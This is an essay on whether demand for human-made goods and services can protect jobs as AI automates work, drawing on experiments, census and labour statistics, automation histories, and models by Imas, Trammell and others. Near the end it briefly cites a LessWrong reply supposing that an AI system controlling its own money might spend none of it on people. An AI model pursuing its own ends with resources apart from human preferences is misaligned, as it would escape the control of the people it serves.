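A preference for human work can help workers only if buyers know which work is human. In the game experiment, customers who had not been told who designed a game could not tell AI-designed games from human-designed ones. They put the chance that the designer was a person at 59 percent for the AI's games and 58 percent for the human ones.

People do slightly better with pictures. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed a public test from 2024 in which 11,123 people judged whether a human or an AI had made each of 50 pictures. The typical participant was right 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Image generators have improved since, so the task is probably harder now.

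Participants also named their favourite picture, and they tended to think a human had made it, whether or not one had. They judged their favourite to be human-made 77 percent of the time, while other people judged those pictures to be human-made only 55 percent of the time. People may take being moved by a picture as a sign that a person made it, or they may like a picture more because they already believe a person made it. Chen and colleagues can't fully separate these explanations. They found the same pattern in an experiment with poems, in which people rated each poem before guessing who wrote it.

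Even among the people most hostile to AI art, 47 percent chose an AI-made work as their favourite, compared with 60 percent of the people who liked AI art most. In every group, between a third and two-fifths of people had an AI-made favourite that they believed a human had made. A seller may therefore be able to charge a human premium for AI-made art that people like, without lying, by not saying where it came from.

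Labels could solve this problem if buyers trusted them. In the break-even example, the human-made print this time costs $40, an equally good AI-made print costs $10, and premiums are spread evenly from $0 to $50. If everyone trusts the label, 40 percent of buyers choose the human-made print. If buyers think some labels are false, each labelled print is worth less to them.

| Share of "human-made" labels that buyers think are true | Premium a buyer needs | Buyers who choose the labelled print |
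|---|---|---|
| 100% | $30.00 | 40% |
| 90% | $33.33 | 33% |
| 80% | $37.50 | 25% |
| 60% | $50.00 | 0% |

Buyers in this example value human work as much in the last row as in the first. Honest artists lose all their customers because other sellers cheat. The incentive to cheat is strong, since a cheat can sell a $10 print for $40.

Abel and Johnson noted in early 2025 that online retailers had begun to require labels on AI-generated books, and that nobody had yet studied how the labels affected sales. Such a rule relies on sellers to disclose their use of AI, which could cost them money. A certificate for human work would instead require honest makers to show how they had worked. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as human-made. A game that a person designed and an AI coded might qualify under some definitions but not others.

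Workers who serve customers in person, such as hairdressers, rarely have to prove that a human is doing the work. It is much harder to prove that a person wrote a message or translated a document. Patients in the Swedish therapy trial tended to doubt that a human had written the AI feedback they received under a therapist's name, and a real therapist working by text could face the same suspicion. Remote workers may therefore have trouble charging more for human work, even when customers would gladly pay for it.

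## What happened to jobs that machines could already do?

Machines have been able to do some jobs for decades, so these jobs provide a longer, though less controlled, test of the preference for human providers than any experiment. Ozimek bases his argument about the "human touch" on such cases and concludes that there will always be demand for some human work.

A job's survival supports that conclusion only if the machine could do all of the work, did it as well and as cheaply as a person, and was easy for customers to choose. Few of Ozimek's examples meet all these conditions.

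### Pianists and player pianos

In 1895 Edwin Votey invented the player piano, which plays music encoded as holes in a roll of paper. The operator had to pump the pedals but didn't need to know how to play. Ozimek points out in EIG's essay that hotels, bars and restaurants still hire pianists, while player pianos have almost vanished. He thinks listeners prefer a human player.

People may well prefer a human pianist, but the player piano also had to compete with recordings. A hotel that wants cheap piano music can play a recording, which costs almost nothing and doesn't require a piano. The player piano would probably have disappeared even if nobody cared whether a person was playing. We also don't know how many pianists still make a living by performing, because the available figures group them with other musicians.

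Chess is a better example of a preference for humans that has lasted even though machines are superior. Cardiff Garcia raises it in the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Human Touch* (2026), a podcast interview with Ozimek. Computers easily beat the best human players, yet many people still want to watch humans play, and accusing a player of secretly using a computer causes a scandal. A contest between people is a human-intrinsic good, so a stronger machine does not replace it. But millions of people can watch the same few players, so this kind of demand may not create many jobs.

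### Musicians and recordings

Recordings did much more damage to musicians than the player piano did. Cinemas used to employ musicians to accompany silent films. *The Jazz Singer*, the first full-length film with synchronised recorded music, came out in 1927. Musicians set up the Music Defense League, which spent hundreds of thousands of dollars campaigning against "canned music". The campaign failed, and the job of cinema musician disappeared.

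Ozimek replies that musicians as a whole did well. More than 200,000 people in the United States now work as musicians or composers, more than at any time since 1850. But a reader pointed out on the website of the Economic Innovation Group, the think tank where Ozimek is chief economist, that the population has grown much faster. The reader calculated that there are about half as many musicians per head as in 1900.

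Census figures support the calculation only if one ignores a change in who counts as a musician. Chest of Books' *Population At Least 10 Years Of Age Engaged In Gainful Occupations* reprints a table that matches the 1900 census categories and lists 92,174 "musicians and teachers of music". The 1900 population was 76.2 million, according to Wikipedia's *1910 United States census*, which gives about 121 per 100,000 people. Today's figure of 200,000, in a population of about 340 million, is about 59 per 100,000.

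However, the 1900 figure includes teachers, while Ozimek describes his figure as covering musicians and composers. If just over half of the 1900 group only taught, there has been no fall. That is possible, since 57 percent of the group were women, many of whom probably gave lessons. According to the Census Bureau's *Report on Occupations*, enumerators recorded only the occupation that earned a person the most money, so they would have listed a shopkeeper who played at dances as a shopkeeper.

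A narrower modern count makes a fall look more likely. Data USA's *Musicians and singers* puts their number at 106,092 in 2024, almost the same as in 2018. This is about 31 for every 100,000 people. The number of performers per head could have stayed the same since 1900 only if about three-quarters of the 1900 group were teachers. Musicians per head have probably declined, but the claim that they have halved is weakly supported.

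Most musicians do not earn much either. Their average pay in 2024 was $39,480, compared with $69,878 for all workers. Earnings were also more unequal among musicians than among workers in general, with a few stars earning fortunes and many bands playing in bars for very little. One reason for the low pay may be that people enjoy playing music enough to accept it, so plenty of musicians are available even when demand is modest.

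Ozimek conjectures that the human touch is a normal good, meaning that people buy more of it as their incomes rise. Several readers of his essay argued about whether this is true of musicians, since Americans have become far richer without hiring more musicians per head. One defended Ozimek by saying that richer people do buy more live music at any given time, and that demand fell over the years because recordings arrived. This is correct as economics, but it doesn't help Ozimek much. Horses were also a normal good in 1880 and still are, but there are far fewer of them now. Rising incomes may likewise fail to sustain demand for a human service if people find something they like better.

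### Waiters and table tablets

In 2007 the restaurant entrepreneur Jack Baum asked a class of business students in Texas to find a faster way for diners to pay. The result was Ziosk, a tablet that sits on the table and lets customers order and pay without a waiter. It appeared in 125 branches of the chain Chili's in 2013 and is now in thousands of restaurants. Many other restaurants let customers order on their own phones.

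Waiting tables is still one of the largest occupations in the country. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Waiters and Waitresses* profile lists 2,284,400 jobs in 2025. The Bureau projects 2 percent growth by 2035, whereas the earlier projection Ozimek quoted was a 1 percent fall. The Bureau expects ordering kiosks and takeaway meals to limit growth. Waiters earned a median of $16.94 an hour including tips, about 69 percent of the median for all workers.

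The machines Ozimek describes can't do a waiter's whole job, although he writes that on paper, machines have been able to for over a decade. The Bureau's list of a waiter's duties includes carrying trays, clearing tables and checking the age of people who order alcohol. A tablet does none of this, so a restaurant that buys tablets still needs someone to bring the food. Waiters are therefore mainly an example of a job in which machines leave some tasks for people to do.

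At Olive Garden, an Italian-style restaurant chain, customers can order and pay by tablet whenever they like, but a waiter still greets them, offers to take the order and checks on them during the meal. Ozimek takes this as a strong signal that the waiter adds something the tablet can't. That may be true, but the waiter has to come to the table anyway, and a friendly question takes little extra time. Ozimek also says that paying by tablet lets each waiter serve more tables. The restaurant will then need fewer waiters unless more customers come.

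Expensive restaurants provide better evidence. Ozimek observes that they are less likely to use tablets and often have more staff than they need to serve the food. He once visited one where two men did nothing but open the front door and greet customers by name. Automatic doors have been able to do the first half of that job for decades, so the restaurant was evidently paying for something else, either warmth or the kind of display that Veblen saw in footmen. Ozimek doesn't say how many waiters work in such restaurants.

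### Cashiers and self-checkout

American supermarkets have had self-checkout machines for more than twenty years, and Ozimek says they have failed to replace 3.2 million cashiers. In its *Cashiers* profile, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists slightly fewer, 3,106,300 in 2025, and projects a loss of 200,600 jobs, or 6 percent, by 2035, even though it expects retail sales to grow. Cashiers' median pay was $15.81 an hour, about 65 percent of the median for all workers.

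Self-checkout is a poor test of whether shoppers prefer people, because the customer does most of the cashier's work. Someone with a full trolley may queue for a cashier to avoid scanning and bagging forty items. A machine that scanned and bagged everything itself would be a fairer test. Shops with self-checkout also still need staff to watch the machines, approve alcohol sales and handle returns.

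The Bureau attributes the projected decline to online shopping as well as self-checkout. Customers who order groceries from home don't need a cashier, even if they would have enjoyed talking to one.

### Travel agents and online booking

Travel agents have lost a far larger share of their jobs than waiters or cashiers. Garicano, in Silicon Continent, cites a fall of more than 60 percent, a figure from Ernie Tedeschi of Stripe Economics. Official counts show a smaller fall. Eldred's *What the Decline of Travel Agents Could Mean* cites 111,130 agents at the start of the dot-com bubble and 68,680 in 2016. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Travel Agents* profile lists 61,500 jobs in 2025, 45 percent below the first figure. The true fall was probably larger, because the earlier survey left out self-employed agents and the 2025 figure includes them. The number of agents per 100,000 Americans fell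 from about 40 in the late 1990s to about 18 now.

The travel agents who remain seem to earn more. Garicano reports that average weekly pay at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025. These agents began charging planning fees and joined luxury networks that could get their clients upgrades. Garicano thinks they earn more because the internet left them the more valuable part of the job.

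But average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise. Suppose six of a travel agency's ten agents earn $800 a week and the other four earn $1,050, so the average is $900. If the six lose their jobs, the average rises to $1,050. In a personal blog post comparing travel agents with programmers, the software developer Alderson writes that around 60,000 agents left the profession between 2000 and 2020, and that most did not move upmarket.

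The pay figures also cover everyone in the industry, including people who are not travel agents. The Bureau of Labor Statistics noted that internet-only firms were gaining a share of the travel agency industry in the late 1990s. If those firms employ well-paid programmers, average pay at travel agencies can rise while agents' own pay stays the same. The Bureau puts median pay for agents themselves at $50,160 in 2025, close to the $50,980 for all workers. Agents are therefore not badly paid now, but a single year's figure can't show how much their relative pay has risen since 2000.

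Other things besides online booking hurt travel agencies. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, people flew less, and agencies' output fell by 13.1 percent that year. Airlines had also stopped paying them commission by 2002, according to Alderson. Online booking made it easier for airlines to do this, because passengers had another way to book. In 2002, agencies' output fell by only another 0.4 percent, but staff hours fell by 13.2 percent. That year's fall in demand cannot explain such a large cut in hours, although some agencies may have delayed layoffs after the attacks.

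Eldred points out that Frey and Osborne's 2013 study gave travel agents a low probability of automation. By then, much of the decline in their number had already happened, and the remaining agents had work that was harder to automate. The Bureau expects their number to stay flat until 2035, because some people want advice on unusual destinations and help when a trip goes wrong. It adds that AI tools may limit demand by making it easier for travellers to plan their own trips. In the trade press, however, Saltzman's *Is A.I. Pushing Travel Advisors More Toward Luxury?* (2026) raises the possibility that agents will have to concentrate on rich clients to survive.

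### Eatsa, a restaurant without waiters

Eatsa opened in San Francisco in 2015 and sold cheap bowls of quinoa. Customers ordered by phone or tablet and collected their food from a cubbyhole with their name on it. Five or six cooks worked out of sight. In a Financial Times essay, reprinted in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Automated, but Not Antisocial* (2015), one writer welcomed Eatsa as a test of the belief that people's desire for contact will always create plenty of service jobs. He enjoyed eating with friends but found waiters mostly a distraction. He predicted that the Eatsa model would "expand widely" to cafés, fast-food outlets and even some good table-service restaurants.

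Two years later, Eatsa closed five of its seven restaurants. A spokeswoman said the main challenge had been "getting the food product right" (*High-tech Eatsa closes majority of its units*, Restaurant Business). The company also admitted that it had opened too many restaurants too quickly (Maze, 2017, *Eatsa closes all but 2 locations*). The last two closed in 2019.

There is no direct evidence that customers missed the waiters. They may just have got tired of quinoa, although Eatsa had a reason to blame the food, since it was trying to sell its technology to other restaurants at the time. Nobody compared Eatsa with an otherwise identical restaurant that had serving staff, which would have been a proper test. Eatsa also wasn't completely without serving staff, because each restaurant had a "concierge" to answer questions. Disability-rights advocates sued Eatsa because blind people couldn't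 use its technology, and the company agreed to make changes.

The company stayed in business after its restaurants closed. It renamed itself Brightloom in July 2019, raised $30 million and licensed software from Starbucks, according to Axios' *Eatsa partners with Starbucks, rebrands as Brightloom* (2019). David Friedberg, who helped create Eatsa, told AFN's *Eatsa is dead; long live Brightloom!* (2019) that by late 2017 more than half of its staff were finding sites, fitting out restaurants and hiring people to work in them. Selling the technology to existing chains looked like a better business. Pizza Hut was already testing a Brightloom system for customers to collect pizzas.

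The 2015 prediction was wrong about the chain and about restaurants without visible staff, but partly right about the technology. Ordering on a screen and collecting from a counter have spread widely, though most of the restaurants that adopted them kept some staff. The Bureau now cites kiosks and takeaway meals as reasons restaurants will need fewer waiters.

### Starbucks and Klarna change course

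Starbucks is a common example of a company that automated too much. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason*, reported in April that the coffee chain had spent years cutting staff and automating processes, but that its chief executive, Brian Niccol, was now hiring more baristas and rolling back automation. The chain had also introduced handwritten notes on cups, ceramic mugs and comfortable seats. Imas sees this as a sign of a broader demand for human contact. He stresses that customers value baristas simply as people to deal with, even though they are not artists or performers.

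The reversal is evidence that a large company thought more staff would be profitable. It is much weaker evidence of a human premium, because baristas made the coffee both before and after. Customers were comparing an understaffed shop with a better-staffed one, where the queue may move faster and someone has time to correct a wrong order. The mugs and chairs changed too, so staffing was not the only difference. Starbucks also told Lichtenberg that it would expand its use of AI wherever that helped staff and customers, so it has not turned against technology in general.

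In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person, but it kept the assistant for routine enquiries.

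By Klarna's account, the problem was mainly poor performance. A better assistant might solve it, and assistants have improved a lot since 2025. Klarna's promise that customers can always reach a person may reflect a preference for human help that would persist as assistants improve, but it could also be a safeguard against the assistant's mistakes. A small team might be enough to keep the promise. Reversals also attract more attention than automation that companies stick with. American customer service employment was falling quickly the year Klarna changed course.

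### Copying the worker or removing the need for one

In several of these cases, products that made a worker unnecessary did better than machines that imitated one. The player piano imitated the pianist and disappeared, but sound films ended the job of cinema musician by making live accompaniment unnecessary. In *Can We See the Impact of Automation in the Economics Statistics?*, Pueyo argues that the number of travel agents halved because of the internet, not because some agencies automated and outcompeted the rest. Mobile banking similarly reduced the need for bank tellers.

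An automated copy of a worker's service usually attracts customers mainly by its lower price, because it offers the same service without the person. A different product can offer things the worker could not. A recording plays at any hour, and a booking website lets a traveller compare hundreds of hotels at midnight. These advantages make *q* large in the break-even condition, so even customers who like dealing with a person may switch.

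This pattern is partly a result of which examples people choose. Ozimek looks for jobs that still exist, which may leave out jobs that a copy eliminated. Push-button lifts, for example, replaced lift operators and hardly changed the service. The distinction still matters for forecasts. An exposure score would count a chatbot that answers complaints about wrong bills, because it copies a customer service agent, but would miss software that prevents wrong bills and so removes the reason to call.

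When most customers switch to a machine, those who stay are often the ones who most value dealing with a person or have the most complicated needs. The human version can then become a small, more expensive niche, as it has for travel agents. A higher price doesn't guarantee good wages, since live music costs much more than a recording but most performers earn little. The market for the human version can also be large, as restaurants show.

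All four occupations with usable figures have survived, but they employ very different numbers of people. The rates below are based on an assumed population of 340 million.

| Occupation | US jobs or workers | Per 100,000 people | Pay relative to all workers | Projected change, 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 3,106,300 | 914 | 65% | −6% |
| Waiters | 2,284,400 | 672 | 69% | +2% |
| Musicians and singers | 106,092 | 31 | 56% | – |
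| Travel agents | 61,500 | 18 | 98% | 0% |

The musicians' figures are for 2024 and compare average pay, while the others are for 2025 and compare medians. In the two largest occupations, the machine leaves much of the work undone, so their size is weak evidence of how many jobs a preference for people could protect. Travel agents faced a more complete substitute. A 1999 prediction that people would still be working as travel agents in 2025 would have been correct, but at least 45 percent of the jobs have gone.

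## Could demand for human providers sustain employment across the economy?

An occupation can lose most of its workers without total employment falling, as long as those workers find other jobs. About 40 percent of American workers were in farming in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent are now. As machines took over most of the work, Americans ate at least as much as before but spent a smaller share of their rising incomes on food, and most of the people who would once have farmed produced other things instead. Imas thinks something similar could happen with AI. He expects spending to move to what he calls the relational sector, where the human element is part of what customers buy.

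Economists have argued for two centuries about whether machines will put people out of work. Imas told Patel that the economist David Ricardo at first welcomed the machines of the Industrial Revolution, but later feared that they would leave workers unemployed. Ricardo was right that machines would take over many jobs of his day, but he did not foresee the new jobs that would appear. In 2026 the employment rate of Americans of prime working age was higher than at any time except around 2000. Imas tells the story to show how unreliable such forecasts are, which is also a reason to treat his own with caution.

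### How cheaper goods could create human jobs

When machines make goods cheaper, the same income buys more. How people spend the money they save depends on each product's income elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases of it rise when income rises by 1 percent and prices stay the same. A product with an elasticity above 1 takes up a growing share of spending as people get richer.

Suppose a household spends $40,000 a year on machine-made goods and $10,000 on human services. AI then halves the price of the goods, so the same goods cost $20,000 and the household has $20,000 left over. If it spends half of that on more goods and half on human services, its spending on services doubles, from 20 to 40 percent of its budget. If it spends the whole $20,000 on more goods, the price cut creates no work for human providers. Imas's argument depends on how households divide this money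 and on whether they still have $50,000 to spend.

He expects much of it to go to people, partly because status and exclusivity depend on comparison with others, so nobody ever has enough of them. He also points to what rich households buy now. In a 2022 government survey, the top fifth of American households by income spent about 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth, but the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. But these categories are only a rough guide to demand for human providers, since the survey counts television sets as entertainment.

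Human services also become more expensive as other work becomes more productive. William Baumol and William Bowen described this effect in a 1965 paper on the performing arts, which EIG's essay cites. Suppose a factory worker makes ten lamps in the time a violinist takes to give a recital, and the two earn the same. A recital costs as much as ten lamps. If factory workers become twice as productive and their pay doubles, the violinist's pay has to double too, or violinists will leave to make lamps. The recital now costs as much as twenty lamps, although it takes as long as before. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and people usually complain about it because it pushes up the cost of schools and hospitals. Imas calls it "a feature, not a bug", because the extra money goes to workers.

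However, the violinist's pay rose because the lamp factory was competing for workers. If the factory no longer needs workers, violinists can't leave for jobs there, and their pay rises only if audiences will pay more to hear them. Human services could still become expensive compared with lamps, but only through demand. Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, models a version of this in which cheaper AI raises pay for skills that people learn from first-hand experience. The result depends on there always being tasks that only humans do and that complement what AI does.

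### What people bought as they got richer

Imas's main historical evidence comes from *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, a 2015 working paper by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, revised in 2019. They studied how workers in 39 countries moved between agriculture, manufacturing and services after the Second World War, and attributed over 75 percent of the movement to rising incomes rather than to changes in relative prices.

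In a 2020 draft, Comin and colleagues put the figure at over 73 percent. Income explains 98 percent of the shift between agriculture and manufacturing, but the shift from manufacturing to services is less clear-cut. Income effects alone account for 84 percent of it and price effects alone for 27 percent. These add up to more than 100 percent because the two effects are not independent. The percentages are shares of the changes that their model predicts within countries, and the model fits services much less well than agriculture. Using a different model and American data, Timo Boppart found that income and prices mattered about equally.

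The finding that people want different things as they get richer seems solid, but it is much weaker evidence that they want more human contact, because "services" includes banks, airlines and software companies. The estimated elasticity of services is also modest in rich countries. It averaged 1.14 across the sample, but was only 1.04 in the Netherlands in 2000. At that rate, if Dutch spending doubled and prices stayed the same, services would rise from, say, 70 percent of spending to 72 percent. This is partly arithmetic, since elasticities have to average 1 across everything people buy, so the elasticity of a category that already takes most of the budget cannot be far above 1. Relational services might have a much higher elasticity, but Comin and colleagues did not estimate it.

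In *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, Hubmer (2023) traced how much labour went into everything American households bought, including suppliers' labour, and found that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services. Economic growth should therefore raise labour's share of national income.

The American labour share has fallen since the early 1980s. In a 2018 draft, Hubmer explained this by the falling price of equipment. Compared with consumer goods, equipment became about 3 percent cheaper each year until 1982 and about 6 percent cheaper after that. Richer customers' taste for labour-intensive products made up for the jobs that firms gave to machines in the earlier period, but not in the later one. Imas and his critics both cite this work, because it supports his claim about what richer people buy but also shows that technology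 can outweigh the effect of their purchases. However, it does not measure a preference for human providers, since a hand-finished sofa can be labour-intensive even if the buyer would be just as happy with one made by a robot.

### A model in which workers receive almost all income

Philip Trammell's essay for Forethought contains a simple model in which a mild preference for people is enough to keep the labour share high. A person's satisfaction is

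u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods per person, L is the quantity of human services and e is about 2.718. However much people have of each, machine-made goods can give them at most 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1. Nobody needs human services, and the first bit of machine-made goods is worth ten times as much as the first bit of human service.

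In a competitive market, prices are proportional to the satisfaction that one more unit would bring. This is 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human services. Multiplying each by its quantity gives spending, so the labour share is

Le^(−L) ÷ (Le^(−L) + 10Ke^(−K))

Human time is limited, so suppose L stays at 1 while machines produce more and more.

| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Labour share | Machine-made goods that one unit of labour buys |
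|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.27 |
| 5 | 52% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 99% | 810 |

When K doubles from 5 to 10, people have twice as many machine-made goods, but an additional one is worth only about 1/150 as much to them. Total spending on these goods falls sharply, and people spend nearly all their income on one another's services.

Human services are also a luxury in this model. When K is 5, someone with less than about 38 percent of the average budget buys none, while an extremely rich person spends about five-sixths of their budget on them. Trammell points out that standard models of automation tend to miss these possibilities because they combine everything people buy into a single quantity called output.

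### Why Trammell expects the labour share to fall anyway

The model works because machine-made goods have a ceiling of 10 and nothing else is scarce. Trammell doubts that either will be true.

Human labour would have to compete for spending with other scarce things, such as land, and with what Trammell calls contest goods. If two companies suing each other both double their spending on AI lawyers, neither is any closer to winning, but neither dares to spend less. Spending on military equipment, marketing and cybersecurity can also keep rising without satisfying anyone, and in his scenario the money goes to the owners of machines. Performers' current share of the economy is also small. According to Forethought, arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent of American GDP, slightly less than mining, and wages in those industries come to less than 0.6 percent of GDP.

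Human services also compete for the buyer's time, as in Trammell's taxi example. He extends the point to appetite, stamina and space at home. A buyer can eat only one dinner, so choosing a meal cooked by a person means giving up one that a machine might cook better. People already spend more in total on films than on live theatre, even though theatre tickets often cost more.

His most important objection concerns new products. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 who observe that people will eventually have all the horses, cheese and yurts they want. A song will still take a singer's time, so these economists predict that people will eventually spend all their money on songs. A thousand years later, people spend almost none of their money on songs, largely because inventors created cars, smartphones and other things that no number of horses could replace.

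Trammell includes this in the model by letting new inventions raise the ceiling on satisfaction from machine-made goods. That satisfaction becomes N(1 − e^(−K/N)), where N is the range of products available. Suppose K and N are both 10 and L is 1, which gives a labour share of 9 percent. If machines then produce ten times as much of the same products, so that K is 100 and N is still 10, the labour share rises to 99 percent. If N also rises to 100, the labour share falls to 1 percent. The preference for people is equally strong in both cases, so the difference comes from how fast machines, and the AI that designs their products, create new products that people want.

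Trammell compares human workers with Coca-Cola. Only Coca-Cola can sell its original drink, but that drink's share of American soda sales fell from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent today because rivals kept inventing alternatives. The comparison is a little unfair to workers, because people can also invent new kinds of human service. One reader of Imas's essay mentions a man in the Virgin Islands who uses a drone to photograph tourists in transparent kayaks. A new service can raise what people will pay for human time, but it does not create more of that time, whereas a factory can also make more of a new gadget.

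In the past, new products usually needed workers to make them. Struck and Velic (2019), in *Automation, New Technology and Non-Homothetic Preferences*, explain in this way why labour has kept a substantial share of income through centuries of automation. In their model, demand keeps moving towards more sophisticated goods. This shift would not protect workers if machines could also make those goods, which is the situation Trammell considers. He accepts that his conclusion is uncertain, and that some things, such as football between human players, may never have a substitute that people prefer.

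### Where Imas and Trammell disagree

Imas first said that they were asking different questions, Trammell about what happens to the labour share in the very long run and Imas about which sectors would gain spending and workers in rich countries. In the comments below Imas's essay, Trammell replied that in that case his own analysis was the relevant one for the labour share, because Imas's formal model left out new products. He wrote that rich people have spent more than poor people on human-intrinsic goods since the Dark Ages, and that society has become hundreds of times richer, yet spending on human performers is still close to zero.

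Imas answered that performers were the wrong example because the relational sector also includes education, care, therapy and hospitality, and is already a large part of the economy. As machines take over the rest of a nurse's or teacher's job, he argued, the human part will become the main thing customers pay for. He also rejected the comparison with the Middle Ages, because medieval lords had no factories to buy from, while today's billionaires do and still spend a lot on personal chefs and handmade clothes.

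Trammell was not persuaded by the example of billionaires, who can buy only what exists and perhaps hire chefs because nobody has yet invented something they would like better. He argued that a future middle-class family could be richer than today's billionaires and still spend less on human providers. But he agreed that if medicine or coffee shops count as partly relational, the share of spending on relational goods may have risen a lot over time. Imas conceded that he had overstated the difference between their questions. Both expect new products, but they disagree about whether those products will draw more spending away from human providers than rising incomes add.

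Trammell seems right that today's spending is weak evidence about products that do not exist yet, and Imas seems right that singers and ballerinas are too narrow a category. But a broader category includes jobs that only partly depend on a human provider. A school, for example, pays a teacher to explain fractions, mark homework and keep order as well as to care about the children. Employment in Imas's broad category starts out large but could shrink as machines take over the other tasks.

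### A smaller share of a larger income

Because of the productivity effect, wages can rise even if the labour share falls sharply. Suppose AI raises national income tenfold and the number of people in work stays the same. The average wage doubles if the labour share falls from 60 to 12 percent, but halves if the share falls to 3 percent.

This has happened on a smaller scale. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that the falling labour share accounted for 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because the automation that reduced it also raised output. Trammell thinks wages would rise in the simplest models of full automation. Human workers could gain from trading with robots, just as Italians earn more because they can trade with the rest of the world. But he also thinks wages could fall to zero if human services were no longer worth a buyer's time.

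Imas claims only that the labour share will remain substantial, not that it will stay where it is. Albrecht (2026) gives a different reason for thinking it will not reach zero in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to an earlier essay by Trammell and Patel. Unless machines can replace people perfectly at everything, the labour share can reach zero only if capital grows without limit relative to labour, so investors would have to keep finding new machines worth buying forever. Suppose savers want a return of 3 percent a year, and AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year because better models keep appearing. A new machine then has to earn 33 percent a year, however many machines already exist. If returns fall below that, investors stop adding to the stock and the labour share settles at some level above zero.

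This is a good argument against treating a labour share of zero as inevitable, but the share could still be very low. Trammell notes that a share below 5 percent would have much the same effect on inequality as a share of zero. Albrecht's model also has only one kind of output, so it leaves out the preference for human providers. If he is right about investment and Imas is right about preferences, the labour share could stay well above zero for two separate reasons.

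### Jobs inside organisations

Garicano disagrees with Imas about where to look for the surviving jobs. In Silicon Continent, he agrees that there will be more therapists, tailors and personal trainers, but asks what will happen to office workers, engineers and middle managers. He expects many of them to stay in jobs whose tasks are hard to separate, or to settle conflicts and take responsibility inside firms. He asserts that what organisations need is "larger" than the customer demand Imas describes.

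He offers no figures for this, and some of the work he describes exists only because firms employ so many people. A manager who decides which of two departments gets more staff would have much less to decide if AI did the work of both. Disputes between owners, customers and regulators would remain, but settling them might take fewer managers.

People could also become hard to fit into a firm that mostly runs on AI. Patel suggested in his interview that AI workers will think thousands of times faster than people and may communicate in ways people cannot follow. Trammell agreed that a firm might then remove a person from the last tenth of a job because the person was slowing down the other nine-tenths. Laws could keep people in these positions for a long time, but customers would have no particular reason to want them there. Relational jobs have an advantage because the customer may be paying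 for a slow conversation.

### Who could afford to hire people?

The household in the earlier example had $50,000 to spend both before and after AI made goods cheaper. But if its income came from a job that AI has taken over, it can't afford more human services. The spending would then have to come from people who own machines, land or shares.

Suppose machines make all goods without workers, and every remaining job is in human services. Workers spend half their wages on one another's services and half on machine-made goods. Half of all wages therefore goes to the owners of machines, and wages can hold steady only if the owners spend the same amount on human services.

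| Share of their income that owners spend on human services | Labour share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 29% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 2% | 4% |

The owners' habits therefore matter far more than the average person's wish for human contact. Even an owner who is fond of human services may spend little of their income on them. Someone who reinvests 90 percent of their income and spends four-fifths of the rest on chefs, tutors and trainers spends only 8 percent of their income on people. Patel points out that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares. Imas replies that the return on investment should fall as capital accumulates, which would encourage owners to spend more. That might take a very long time if AI keeps creating profitable new uses for capital.

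Imas told Patel that AI is unlikely to cause the collapse in demand that writers on AI often worry about, in which displaced workers cannot buy anything, rich people already have everything they want, and the economy shrinks. For that to happen, he argued, the rich would have to stop investing as well as spending. He is probably right about the economy as a whole, but if machines build the new data centres, investment can keep the economy growing without creating jobs, so avoiding a collapse in demand does not guarantee wages.

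One reader of Imas's essay doubted that a small class of owners could want enough service to employ everybody else. If 1 percent of adults owned all the machines, there would be 99 workers for each owner, and at 35 hours a week they could supply 3,465 hours of service. Even if workers bought half of this from one another, each owner would have to buy more than 1,700 hours a week, which is about ten people working around the clock. Some could cook, garden or teach the owner's children, but it is hard to imagine most owners wanting this many. If a fifth of adults owned the machines, each would have to buy only about 70 hours a week on the same assumptions, so broad ownership would help to sustain employment as well as reduce inequality.

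*Don't write off human labor yet*, a reply to Trammell and Patel on the website LessWrong, adds that human labour will persist only if human preferences still determine what markets supply. An AI system that controlled its own money might have no reason to spend any of it on people.

### What the jobs would pay

Full employment would be less reassuring if most of the jobs paid badly. Waiters and cashiers earn about two-thirds as much as the typical American worker, although nurses and therapists earn much more. One reader of Imas's essay worries that students whose parents paid for a degree, expecting it to lead to a professional career, may find that most new jobs are closer to a barista's.

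Past automation gives some support to this worry. Imas told Patel that machines gradually took over the work of American telephone operators between 1920 and 1940. The operators found other jobs, but at lower pay and often with less work than they wanted.

Pay in relational work would depend heavily on how many people moved into it at once. If customers spend $100 billion a year on a service and 2 million people provide it, average pay is at most $50,000. If 2 million displaced office workers join them and spending stays the same, that maximum falls to $25,000. Spending would have to double to keep pay where it was. Training requirements would protect nurses from this competition more than they would protect waiters, at least for a while.

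Pay that looks low could still buy a lot if machines made food, clothes and electronics almost free. A carer might then live much better in those respects than a lawyer does now. But an hour of a carer's wages would still buy only about an hour of another carer's time, so carers could not easily afford the human services that Imas expects to matter most. They might also struggle to afford housing if rich people bid up the price of land.

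### Redistribution and wage subsidies

Ozimek accepts in EIG's essay that AI could leave typical workers behind. In recent decades the median American wage has grown more slowly than the average wage, and he thinks faster productivity growth could widen the gap. He proposes redistributing income, which he considers a political problem rather than an economic one because an economy made much richer by AI could afford it.

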